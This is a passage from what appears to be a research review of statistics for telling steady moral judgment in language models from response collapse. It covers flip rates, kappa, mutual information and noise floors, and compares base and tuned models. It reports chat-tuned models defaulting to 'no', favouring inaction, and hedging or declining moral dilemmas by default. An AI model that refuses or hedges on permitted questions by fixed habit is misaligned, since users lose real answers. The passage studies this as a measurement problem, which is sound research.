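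A further experiment shows that a small shift need not come from a principle. The researchers recorded Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) for base and changed dilemmas and averaged the difference between them. When they subtracted that average as the model read new dilemmas, the shifts fell to zero or below, while its scores on general tests fell by only 1 to 3 points. The model looked more steadfast only because the subtraction had weakened its response to the change.

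### Added consequences in a 2024 study

*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) had already found that larger models tended to keep their answers when the facts changed. It tested 20 models, all of which have since been replaced, on 1,730 dilemmas between two good values. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must choose between telling the truth and being loyal to him.

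Yuan and colleagues had each model choose an action in a dilemma, then asked again after adding a bad consequence to that action and a good one to the alternative. GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6% of dilemmas. Qwen2-72B, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 changed theirs in 9% to 10%, and the much smaller Qwen2-7B in 31.9%. The researchers concluded that larger models lean towards deontology, the view that duties matter more than outcomes.

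Wording changes in the same study weaken that conclusion. Swapping the order of the two actions changed Llama-3-70B's choice in 8.3% of dilemmas, almost as often as the consequences did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 3.9%. The consequences therefore had little effect on Llama beyond what a trivial edit could produce, and its few changes may not have been responses to the facts. The consequences may also have added little new information. Two language models wrote them along with the dilemmas, and many readers would already have guessed that exposing an affair could end a marriage.

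The models changed their choices much more often when the prompt stated that the opposing value was more important, with GPT-4o switching in 71.0% of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83.1%. So their answers were not fixed in the way response collapse requires. They don't look like firm convictions either, since someone who put truth above loyalty on principle would not reverse that ranking because a questioner ranked them the other way.

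Developers train assistants to follow the questioner's values, and this can be the right behaviour. But it is only weak evidence of moral judgment, because a model told to rank loyalty above truth only has to work out which action is loyal. Changes to the consequences did not indicate an answer in this way, and GPT-4o changed its answer on one dilemma in eighteen.

### Principles stop applying when their subject disappears

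A person with firm principles may also give the same answer when the facts change. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong will refuse to lie to save a friendship, a job or a life. Like a model with a fixed answer, this person would change nothing on the added-consequences test and would show shifts close to zero on Contextual MoralChoice. Treating this consistency as response collapse would be absurd. The same objection applies to any contrast pair that relies on a fact the principle treats as irrelevant.

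A scope test avoids this problem by changing the facts that the principle depends on. More suffering does not weaken the legalist's objection to smuggling, but making smuggling legal removes it. A fixed answer does not depend on the facts of the case, so it stays the same after both changes.

| Apparent rule | Change that leaves the rule in force | Change that removes its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Do not break the law | The medicine is for your own child | The government has legalised the medicine |
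| Keep your promises | Breaking the promise would help more people | The person you promised has released you from it |
| Follow orders | More civilians are in danger | The commander has withdrawn the order |
| Do not deceive your friend | The truth would hurt more | Your friend has asked you to plan a surprise |

Someone who follows a firm principle keeps the same verdict after the changes in the middle column but changes it after those in the last. A model that has collapsed to a fixed answer keeps its verdict after both, while someone who weighs all the considerations may change it after either. The last column therefore separates firm principle from collapse, and the middle column shows how much weight the principle is given.

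A good first test would be to have the commander withdraw the military order in Sauter and Schirmer's survey dilemmas. Models' answers barely changed when the danger to civilians became more vivid. A model that holds back because of the order should act once it is withdrawn, so if the model still holds back, the order was not its reason.

Libert and colleagues' leak scenario contains something close to this test, since the instruction to wait no longer applies once a manager approves the intervention. The models that kept to one course as the stakes rose, and still acted on the approval, behaved as if they had a firm rule with the right scope, at least in that scenario.

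A good scope test has to keep the words that might trigger a habitual response. MINT Lab's summary cites a 2022 study by Jin and colleagues, which found that models judging when to break a rule relied heavily on literal rules and associations between words. If the edited dilemma omits "illegal", a model that refuses whenever it sees that word will stop refusing and seem to understand the law. A better version says that the medicine was illegal until last month, when the government approved it. A model that still refuses is probably reacting to the word, much as a model can hedge on abortion because of the topic rather than the case.

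The edited case should also require judgment. Almost any model will agree that a parent may collect a legal prescription from a pharmacy, so a correct answer there is little evidence of how it handles hard cases. The promise example can stay nontrivial because the action might still disappoint the person who released you from the promise, or cost someone else money.

Passing the test shows that an answer depends on the rule's subject, but not that the rule is a good one or that the model responds to anything else. A model that obeyed every law and ignored all other considerations would always pass on legality but fail on promises and orders, so a researcher has to test several rules before drawing a conclusion about the model as a whole.

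### When people disagree about which facts matter

The scope test uses facts whose importance is hard to dispute, but most contrast pairs are more contentious. The human survey found that people break rules more readily for their own family, but an impartial judge may think they are wrong to do so. Using human shifts as the target would penalise a model for being fairer than the average respondent.

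Sauter and Schirmer describe three positions: models should decline moral dilemmas, follow rules consistently, or weigh circumstances roughly as people do. They do not choose among these, but they suggest that how sensitive a model should be to circumstances depends on its job. A legal system might need to ignore family ties that a personal assistant should take into account. Snoswell and colleagues make the wider point that reasonable people can disagree about a case, so often no single verdict is correct. Only 10 of the 69 papers in their survey assessed whether a verdict fell within reasonable bounds.

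A researcher can avoid taking sides by checking whether any reasonable view fits all the answers to several contrast pairs. For the medicine dilemma, the table compares three people with different moral outlooks and a model that always says "do not". Bold marks a change from the starting verdict.

| Version of the case | Person who weighs total benefit | Person who obeys the law | Person who puts family first | Fixed answer |
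|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger needs a banned medicine, and nothing else would help | Bring it in | Do not | Do not | Do not |
| The patient is your own child | Bring it in | Do not | **Bring it in** | Do not |
| The medicine has become legal | Bring it in | **Bring it in** | **Bring it in** | Do not |
| A local pharmacy sells a legal medicine that works as well | **Do not** | Do not | Do not | Do not |

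No single change to the facts alters all three people's verdicts, partly because a fact can only overturn a verdict that it counts against. For example, legalisation doesn't change the verdict of someone who was already willing to smuggle. A researcher who tested only the family change would wrongly conclude that two of the three people ignore the facts. Across all the changes, each person's verdict changes at least once, while the fixed answer stays the same.

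A model that answers at random would also change its answers between some rows of the table, so the test needs paraphrases of every row and repeated runs of each prompt. A model with a real view gives the same pattern of answers each time, whichever formula is used to combine the flip rates for changed facts and changed wording.

The researcher also has to decide in advance which views to include. Someone who thinks that only licensed importers should carry medicines across a border would refuse in all four rows, which matches the fixed answer. To distinguish this view from a fixed answer, the set would need another version in which the traveller holds a licence.

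## Statistics that tell steadiness from insensitivity

A statistic must compare answers across questions, as well as within each question, to distinguish a steady judge from a responder that gives every question the same answer. The four artificial responders are useful for testing such statistics because anyone can check the results by hand. As before, each answers ten dilemmas in four wordings, and the noisy weigher differs from the weigher in four of its forty answers. The table adds a coin-flipper, which permits or forbids at random.

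| Statistic | Weigher | Noisy weigher | Hedger | Rule-follower | Coin-flipper (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 1 | 0.6 | 0/0 | 0/0 | about 0 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | about 0.2 |
| Content flip rate | 100% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Wording flip rate | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Content rate minus wording rate | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0.63 | 0/0 | 0/0 | about 0 |

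The figures for the noisy weigher assume that two of its stray answers fall on dilemmas where it usually permits the action and two on dilemmas where it usually forbids it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Fleiss' kappa compares pairwise agreement with the agreement that a responder's overall habits would produce anyway:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the pairwise agreement. P_e is the chance that two answers match if drawn at random from the answers to all dilemmas pooled together. It equals the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share.

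Half of the weigher's forty answers are "permit" and half are "forbid", so P_e is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its P_o is 1, which makes kappa 1. The noisy weigher has the same P_e and a P_o of 0.8, so its kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The hedger and the rule-follower each give the same answer every time, so P_o and P_e are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0.

Software sometimes reports 0/0 as a number. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed on all 14 models. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 whenever the raters use at least two different scores, so the 0.00 probably stands in for 0/0.

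An almost constant responder gets a defined but strange kappa. Suppose the rule-follower slips once and permits the action in one wording of one dilemma. Its P_o is 0.95 and its P_e is 0.951, so its kappa is −0.03. When one answer dominates, chance agreement is so high that even excellent raw agreement gives a kappa near or below zero, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox. It occurs regularly in human ratings. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of how well software extracts legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for two annotators who gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Nearly all their scores were 4 or 5.

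This paradox is why Hejabi and colleagues went back to raw agreement in 2025. Their safeguard against collapse, F1, needs an agreed answer key, which moral dilemmas lack. Without a key, the low kappa is useful, because 95% agreement is no more than one would expect from a responder that forbids the action 39 times in 40 whatever the dilemma.

Kappa has a different flaw, which is that it does not distinguish a responder that nearly always forbids from a set of dilemmas that nearly all deserve "forbid". Suppose the noisy weigher judges one permissible action and nine impermissible ones, and one of its four stray answers falls on each of four impermissible actions. Its pairwise agreement is still 0.8, but P_e rises to 0.68 and kappa drops from 0.6 to 0.375, although the responder is as steady as before. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing dilemmas that would split a reasonable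 judge's verdicts about evenly.

The usual corrections to kappa make it harder to tell steadiness from insensitivity. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice in India, replaces kappa with a prevalence-adjusted version, (k × P_o − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of possible answers. That is sensible when validators approve nearly every translation because the translations are good. But the formula gives the hedger and the rule-follower a perfect 1, and so does Gwet's AC1, used in the geospatial study. Both avoid the paradox by removing the part of kappa that reacts to a constant answer. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports kappa beside raw agreement, because a model that almost always says "yes" will agree with itself whatever it reads. Reporting both is better, since response collapse produces high agreement with a low or undefined kappa.

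### How much an answer reveals about the dilemma

Suppose someone sees only a responder's answer and has to guess which dilemma produced it. An answer from the hedger is no help at all. Mutual information measures how much help an answer gives:

I = H(all answers) − H(answers within a dilemma)

H is entropy. The first term is the entropy of all forty answers pooled together, and the second is the entropy of the four answers to each dilemma, averaged over the ten dilemmas. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

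The weigher's answers split evenly overall and never vary within a dilemma, so its mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The noisy weigher's answers split three to one in four dilemmas, and a three-to-one split has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Its average entropy within a dilemma is therefore 0.32 bits, and its mutual information is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits. The hedger and the rule-follower each have a mutual information of 0 − 0 = 0 bits, whereas their kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

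Small samples inflate the measure. With four wordings, a coin-flipper's answers often agree within a dilemma, so the formula gives about 0.2 bits when the true value is zero. A researcher can estimate this inflation by shuffling the forty answers among the dilemmas many times and recomputing the measure each time. For the noisy weigher, the shuffled answers also average 0.20 bits, so its 0.68 is well above the level expected by chance.

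A more serious limit is that mutual information counts any dependence on the dilemma, even on irrelevant features. A responder that permits only the actions described in more than fifty words gets a full bit if half of the dilemmas are that long. So does a responder that reverses all the weigher's verdicts. A model that hedges on a memorised list of sensitive topics and answers everything else would score well too. High mutual information rules out total collapse but doesn't show that the right facts drive the answers.

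### A 2024 proposal with two numbers

In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) had already tried to go beyond a single score. They tested models on text classification, such as sorting questions by what they ask about, using 30 rephrased versions of each instruction. Their *sensitivity* is the entropy of a model's answers to one item across the rephrasings, scaled from 0 to 1. Their *consistency* compares two items from the same class. It is 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of the model's answers to each item, so it equals 1 when the distributions are identical.

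When the prompt described each class in detail, Llama 3 and Mixtral had similarly low sensitivity to rephrasing on CommitmentBank, a data set with three classes (0.016 and 0.013), but their consistency was 0.96 and 0.70. Mixtral gave steady answers that often differed between items of the same class, and its F1 was 0.79 against Llama 3's 0.92.

Errica and colleagues suggest choosing models with low sensitivity and high consistency. The hedger gets the ideal value on both, a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1, because it treats every item alike. They also report F1, which would expose the hedger on a labelled task. Their proposal does not compare items of different classes. Computing the similarity used for consistency across classes would add that comparison, and would give the weigher 0 and the hedger 1.

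### Two flip rates

Pairs of dilemmas that deserve different verdicts provide that comparison without a full answer key. The researcher writes a partner for each of the ten dilemmas, carefully reversing the decisive fact. The content flip rate is the share of comparisons between a dilemma and its partner in which the verdict changes. The wording flip rate is the share of comparisons between two wordings of the same dilemma in which the verdict changes. The useful quantity is the content flip rate minus the wording flip rate.

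The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for the weigher. For the noisy weigher, suppose that the partner of each troublesome dilemma is also troublesome, with one stray answer in four. Comparing every wording of such a dilemma with every wording of its partner gives 16 comparisons, and the verdict changes in 10 of them. For each of the other six pairs, it changes in all 16. The content flip rate is therefore 85%, the wording flip rate is 20%, and the difference is 0.65.

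Subtracting the wording flip rate from the content flip rate gives 0 − 0 = 0 for a model that never changes its answer and, on average, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for one that answers at random. The difference alone can't distinguish these models, so the two rates have to appear side by side. The difference can also be negative. A model that permits the action in two of the four wordings, regardless of the dilemma, has a content flip rate of 50% and a wording flip rate of 67%.

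Kappa contains a cruder version of the same subtraction. Its numerator, P_o − P_e, equals the chance that two answers drawn from all the answers differ minus the chance that two answers to the same dilemma differ. The partner design does not need an even mix of verdicts because it uses only pairs of dilemmas that should get different verdicts, whereas kappa uses random pairs, many of which deserve the same verdict. Kilov and colleagues made the same cruder kind of subtraction when they used unrelated cases as their floor.

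The rates ignore direction. A model that permits bringing in the medicine while it is illegal and forbids it once it becomes legal has the two cases backwards, but if it made this kind of error on every pair, its content flip rate would still be 100%. When all reasonable views agree on which way a fact should change the answer, the researcher should count only flips in that direction.

### Splitting the variance

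When a study asks for ratings instead of verdicts, a variance split is the natural tool. If the study poses each dilemma in several wordings and runs each wording several times, the variance of the ratings has three parts, which come from differences between dilemmas, between wordings of a dilemma, and between repeats of the same prompt.

*Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance this way for questions with correct answers. It ran each prompt only once, so its estimate of the wording part includes any variation between repeats, and the study treats that estimate as an upper bound. The noisy weigher also gave only one answer per wording, so we can't tell whether its four stray answers come from wordings that always mislead it or from chance errors that would fall on other wordings in a second run.

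The split also assumes that the wordings have the same meaning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this condition explicit, requiring variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. If a paraphrase of the medicine dilemma accidentally made the patient sound less ill, the split would count a response to content as a response to wording.

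The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of total variance due to differences between dilemmas. With "permit" scored as 1 and "forbid" as 0, the noisy weigher's total variance is 0.25, of which 0.175 (70%) lies between dilemmas and 0.075 within them. The standard estimate of its intraclass correlation is 0.63, because that estimate corrects for the noise in each dilemma's average, while the weigher's is 1.

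For a constant responder every part is zero and the correlation is 0/0 again. Near-constant responders are worse, because they get a number that looks meaningful. Take a hedger that rates every dilemma 5 on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Change to the hedger's forty ratings | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0/0 |
| One rating becomes 6 | 0 |
| Two ratings of the same dilemma become 6 | 0.33 |
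| All four ratings of one dilemma become 6 | 1 |

In practice, all four are hedgers. The correlation is a ratio of two very small quantities, so a one-point change on a single dilemma can move it from one end of its range to the other.

The fix is to report the variance components themselves on a meaningful scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of models standing in for survey respondents, divides both the variance between personas and the variance between repeated calls by the variance among real people's answers. The same scaling could work for dilemmas. If people's average ratings vary widely from one dilemma to the next and a model's hardly vary at all, the model is insensitive, whatever its intraclass correlation.

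### The noise floor

A wording flip rate means little without the noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is rerun. That rate can be high. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave healthcare vignettes to 19 model configurations ten times each. The median share of runs that gave a model's most common rating ranged from 63% to 84% across questions. At 63%, two runs of the same prompt would disagree roughly half of the time.

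*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* is the largest attempt to measure this floor for moral verdicts. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers ran each original post three times, took the majority verdict as the baseline, and then collected 129,156 judgments of edited versions.

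Surface edits, such as changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The study reports a noise floor of 4% to 13%, depending on the model, and concludes that surface edits flip verdicts little more often than rerunning the prompt does. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far above the noise floor.

The second conclusion is solid, but the first depends on how one counts. The reported floor is the share of posts on which the three baseline runs were not all identical. The flip rate compares *one* run on the edited post with the majority verdict. When three runs split two to one, only one of them departs from the majority, so the reported floor overstates how often a single run does. If most posts have a clear verdict with rare slips, a fresh run should differ from the majority about a third as often as the three runs fail to be unanimous. If the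 unstable posts are pure coin tosses between two verdicts, the proportion is two-thirds. Applying these limits to the published figures gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Three runs not all identical | One run against the majority (estimated) | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
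| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

On this reading, surface edits moved three of the four models slightly more than rerunning would. Only DeepSeek's figure could be noise alone. In general, the noise floor should use the same comparison as the flip rate.

Bellibatlu and colleagues apply that rule in their main statistic. They study models that judge other models' text, and they show each judge an item under two wordings of the instruction, twice per wording. They subtract the judge's agreement with itself on the identical prompt from its agreement across the two wordings. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points on average for ratings of summary coherence, and by 3 to 6 points for three other tasks.

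Subtracting a model's agreement across wordings from its agreement on an identical prompt can make a noisy model look less sensitive to wording than it is. On the coherence task, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its rating 99.8% of the time on an identical prompt and 79.2% across wordings, a drop of 20.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its rating 67.0% and 61.6% of the time, a drop of 5.4 points. DeepSeek was less steady on both measures but looks nearly four times less sensitive to wording. The drop depends on the squared difference between the answer probabilities under the two wordings, so a judge that moves from always "yes" to always "no" loses 100 points, while one that moves from 60% "yes" to 40% loses 4. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

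Their correction doesn't address collapse. A judge that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly, so it passes the 90% bar, and rewording doesn't lower that agreement. In an earlier version of their benchmark, which always put the better of two answers first, most judges got a perfect stability score, and a judge that always picked "A" was indistinguishable from a flawless one. The current version shows each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks "A" gets half of the comparisons wrong. Its stability score is still perfect, so the collapse has to be detected from its accuracy.

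### Were the Reddit verdicts collapsed?

The Reddit study has no partner cases, but its results do rule out total collapse. It compared the four models with each other on identical posts and found Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version of the statistic, between 0.32 and 0.62. A model that gives every post the same verdict has a kappa of zero with any model whose verdicts vary. Every pair scored well above zero, so all four models were changing their verdicts with the post.

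Neutral verdicts were the least steady in this study, whereas the hedger's are steady. Verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time under the content edits (one passage of the study gives 30.2%, but also describes this category as the most fragile), and "all at fault" flipped 50.6%. "Other at fault" flipped only 8.9%. This is partly because "other at fault" made up 55.6% of the baseline verdicts, and a wavering answer is more likely to land on a common verdict than a rare one. Still, these models were using the no-blame verdict for close cases, where small edits easily change the answer, and not as a fallback, which would be both common and steady.

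The verdict that best fits that description is "other at fault", which clears the narrator. It may be right, since people who post on the forum are often not to blame. But when the researchers changed only the protocol (the instructions around the story), verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them 1,715 times and the other way 395 times. The researchers had chosen to include many posts where GPT-4.1 blamed the narrator, so some shift back towards the common verdict was likely even without a default. The direction of flips is still worth reporting, because a flip rate doesn't show it.

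Protocol also mattered more than surface wording. The researchers asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions into the system message, which sets a model's general behaviour. Agreement between these protocols was 67.6%, with a kappa of 0.55. Kappa is easy to interpret here because the sample balanced the four kinds of blame, which kept chance agreement down to about 28%. When the researchers dropped the list of verdicts and just showed the story, 21.0% of replies gave no verdict, compared with 2.0% or less when the model had to explain first or when the instructions sat in the system message. A forced choice had been hiding the urge to withhold judgment. (Two people who sorted a sample of these free-form replies agreed on only 66.1% of them, so the exact share is uncertain.)

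### What a report of consistency should contain

A reader can tell steadiness from insensitivity if a study reports the following:

1. The wording flip rate for each type of variant separately, because paraphrase and option order expose different habits.
2. The flip rate for identical repeated prompts, computed with the same comparison and in the same software. Running Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly cut its agreement with itself on coherence ratings from 99.8% to 68.4%.
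3. The content flip rate for partner cases, next to the wording rate, with the direction of the flips.
4. The share of each answer over the whole set, including hedges and refusals, and how the researchers coded them.
5. What a constant answer and a random answer would score on the same questions. In the coherence task, a judge that always answered "4" would match the human ratings 34.8% of the time, and the best real judge managed 45.2%.
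6. The number of separate questions and developers behind the confidence intervals. Forty answers to ten dilemmas are closer to ten observations than to forty. When Bellibatlu and colleagues stopped treating models from one developer as independent, their margins of error grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and two of their four tasks no longer showed a cost of practical importance.

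## Models compared before and after tuning

If preference tuning causes response collapse, a tuned model's answers should depend less on a question's content than its base model's answers do. Researchers have compared base and tuned versions of the same models several times since 2023, usually for other purposes. Their results differ on whether tuning makes models steadier, partly because base models' answers to multiple-choice questions often depend little on the questions' content.

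### Survey questions with loaded wording and typos

Small changes to a survey question can sway people's answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same changes sway language models. They built 2,578 pairs from Pew opinion questions, each with an original question and an altered version. In 739 pairs, the change was one that sways people, such as asking whether something should be forbidden instead of whether it should be allowed. In the other 1,839, the altered version had spelling errors, which don't affect people's answers. Nine models answered every version 50 times by choosing a lettered option.

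Six of the nine models were Llama 2 models, with a base and a chat version at each of three sizes. Meta had trained the chat versions with instruction tuning and RLHF. The chat models' answers generally shifted less than the base models' when the wording was loaded, but more when it was misspelt. Across 29 settings the researchers compared, the typo effect was 81% larger on average in the chat model, and it was larger in 23 of them.

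The typo result counts against the simplest version of the collapse explanation. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also give it to misspelt ones. On the 126 questions with graded scales, spelling errors changed the 13-billion-parameter base model's share of moderate answers by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the chat model's by 9 to 14. Perhaps the errors made some questions unreadable and the chat model gave those a default answer, but then it must have answered the readable versions differently.

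The count of 23 of 29 overstates the evidence. Two of the five question groups contain the same 126 questions and have identical typo results, so the 29 settings are not independent. The effect also comes mainly from the smaller models. At 70 billion parameters, only 4 of the chat model's 15 typo effects were statistically significant.

The other half of the finding, that chat models react less to loaded wording, depends on how the researchers scored the reaction. For the allow/forbid questions, the score is the share of "no" answers to "should this be allowed?" minus the share of "yes" answers to "should this be forbidden?". A perfectly consistent responder scores 0. People tend to score slightly above 0, because they are more reluctant to forbid something than to decline to allow it.

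| Llama 2 size | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −60.4 | −7.1 |
| 13 billion parameters | −55.1 | −7.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | −42.2 | +4.0 |

The base models' scores are large but in the opposite direction from people's. "Yes" was option A in both versions, so a model that always picked A would score −100. A habit of choosing A, or of saying "yes", would therefore produce much of what looks like a strong reaction to the word "forbid".

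None of the chat models' average scores differs significantly from 0, but large changes in opposite directions can average out to near 0. With only 40 of these questions, the published p-values imply that the score on a single question typically lay 40 to 50 points from the average. The chat models' answers often changed a great deal with the wording, but not in a consistent direction. Some of those changes may be legitimate, because the paired questions do not always match. In one printed pair, the original question is about advertisers' use of facial recognition and the altered version is about employers' use of it.

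Scales with a middle option were an exception. When the researchers removed that option, the chat models' share of moderate answers rose by 20 to 26 points, while the base models' share changed by −3 to +12 points. That would happen if the chat models had often chosen the middle option and, without it, moved to the nearest remaining answer, which would be a mild form of the hedge.

Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until the model chose a valid letter. This removed refusals and open-ended hedges from the data, so the study could not have detected a stronger form of response collapse. They also tried to include GPT-4 but dropped it because it rarely gave a valid answer.

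### Base models that ignore the question

The letter habit in the Llama 2 base models is common. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each option letter and calculated the entropy of those probabilities, scaled so that 1 means all options were equally likely.

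Among Americans, entropy varies greatly from question to question. Answers about sex split almost evenly, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models' entropy was similar on these two questions and varied much less across the whole survey than the public's did. Their entropy depended mainly on model size. When the researchers averaged each base model's answers over different orderings of the options, its entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of size.

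Averaging over both option orders affects what that number means. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on A whenever there are two options. With the options in one order, its entropy is 0.47, so its choice seems fairly firm. Averaged over both orders, each answer gets 50% and the entropy is 1, the same as for a model that guesses evenly. The averaged entropy therefore can't distinguish even guessing from a fixed preference for one letter, but in both cases the model isn't using the question.

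Census questions are an odd test of content sensitivity because the prompt describes nobody in particular, so a guess may be the only possible response. Some guesses are still better than others. Most people have not given birth in the past year, so a model that used the information about the world in its training data would lean towards "no" on that question.

Entropy varied substantially from one question to the next in the tuned models, more than in the base models. Tuning therefore seems to have made their answers depend more on what was asked, which is the opposite of collapse. However, it did not reliably move their answers closer to the census. GPT-4's answers matched the public's best, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The tuned models' bias toward the letter A was about as strong as the base models', so the near disappearance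 of that bias in the Llama 2 chat models may not be typical.

When a base model's answers are noisy, tuning can appear to make it more consistent across wordings even if its sensitivity to wording hasn't changed. Suppose a base model answers "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 45% of the time to every wording of a question, and the tuned version answers "yes" 95% of the time to every wording. Two answers to different wordings agree 50.5% of the time before tuning and 90.5% afterwards. Agreement rises by 40 points, although wording has no effect on either model, because the tuned model's answers to each prompt vary less.

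The same problem affects claims about what tuning removes. A base model whose answers don't depend on the facts of a case has no content sensitivity to lose. If its tuned version hedges on every case, tuning has replaced noise with a fixed answer. The answers vary less, but claiming that tuning destroyed the model's judgment requires evidence that the base model's answers depended on the facts.

### Ten tuned copies of one base model

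One way to test a base model fairly is to train it on the task first. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) did this in part of *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, which compares LLaMA-7B with ten models fine-tuned from it, each on a different set of instructions and responses. The tuning was supervised, without the preference tuning that people usually blame for collapse, and the tests covered facts and language instead of morals.

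| Measure | Base model | Ten tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact given when the prompt is paraphrased | 81.9% | 80.5–84.8% |
| Same label given when a text is paraphrased | 84.7% | 84.8–89.4% |
| Consistency when a text is negated | 42.3% | 42.8–51.9% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 31.1% | 33.6–45.3% |
| Gap in exam accuracy between best and worst of three instructions | 1.6 points | 0.2–1.1 points |

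Fierro and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning almost always makes models more consistent. The gains in the first row are small. They treated differences of up to 1.4 points as noise, and by that rule six of the ten models improved at recalling the same fact and four did not change. The exam result is also less impressive than it looks, because the base model's accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a guesser's accuracy hardly depends on the instruction.

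The negation row is the most informative one for collapse. A negated text should generally get a different label, much as a dilemma should get a different verdict when a decisive fact is reversed. A model that drifted towards a single label would become more consistent under paraphrase and worse under negation. All ten tuned models instead scored higher than the base model on both tests, by an average of 1.7 points under paraphrase and 5.0 under negation.

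The researchers first trained all the models in these two rows, including the base model, on each classification task. This removes most of the base model's difficulty with the format, so the comparison is fairer than most. It also means the numbers are for the tuned models after this additional training, not as their developers released them.

Fierro and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in the models' internal representations. They measured how similar a model's encodings of two paraphrases were, then subtracted the similarity of its encodings of two texts with different meanings. On two of three data sets, this gap was wider in all ten tuned models than in the base model. On the third, it widened in eight, stayed the same in one and narrowed in the model trained on shared ChatGPT conversations. If a model were beginning to treat all texts alike, the gap would shrink on every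 data set.

The study suggests that supervised tuning can improve both steadiness and sensitivity on questions with known answers. It leaves open whether this holds when training includes raters' preferences, or when the question is moral and a hedge is an acceptable reply.

### Chat training and the answer "no"

There is evidence that chat training makes a model's verdicts on moral questions depend more on the question's wording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to language models and to people, in three studies with 285, 474 and 491 participants. The models were versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. They favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Most also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question to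 ask the opposite could reverse their advice.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second habit with a person who is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model may answer "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call, and "no" again when asked whether they should stay on it. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers to such opposite phrasings differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

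This result is evidence of a framing effect but doesn't count against collapse, because a model that always answered "no" would also contradict itself whenever the question was reversed.

The omission bias looks more like a strong default than a fixed answer. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it did not. A model that always recommended doing nothing would have chosen it 0% and 100% of the time, so something in the cases that required action still led the models to recommend acting about half the time.

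In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. According to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, one version had only pretraining, one had Meta's tuning for chat, and one, called Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed both biases, and the other two showed neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots.

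The pretrained model showed no bias, which could mean that it judged each dilemma on its merits or that it answered more or less at random. A model that answers at random says "yes" half the time however the question is phrased, so it shows no preference for "no" or for inaction. It would score better on this measure than every chat model and most people.

The Centaur result addresses part of this objection. Centaur was trained to predict people's actual choices, so it is less likely than a raw base model to have been guessing, and it still showed neither bias. Further training therefore does not necessarily produce the "no" habit, and the chat version's training data probably explains the difference. The comparison can't show which part of Meta's training process was responsible, because the chat version was tested only after both supervised tuning and preference tuning.

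### Framing that a base model registers but does not use

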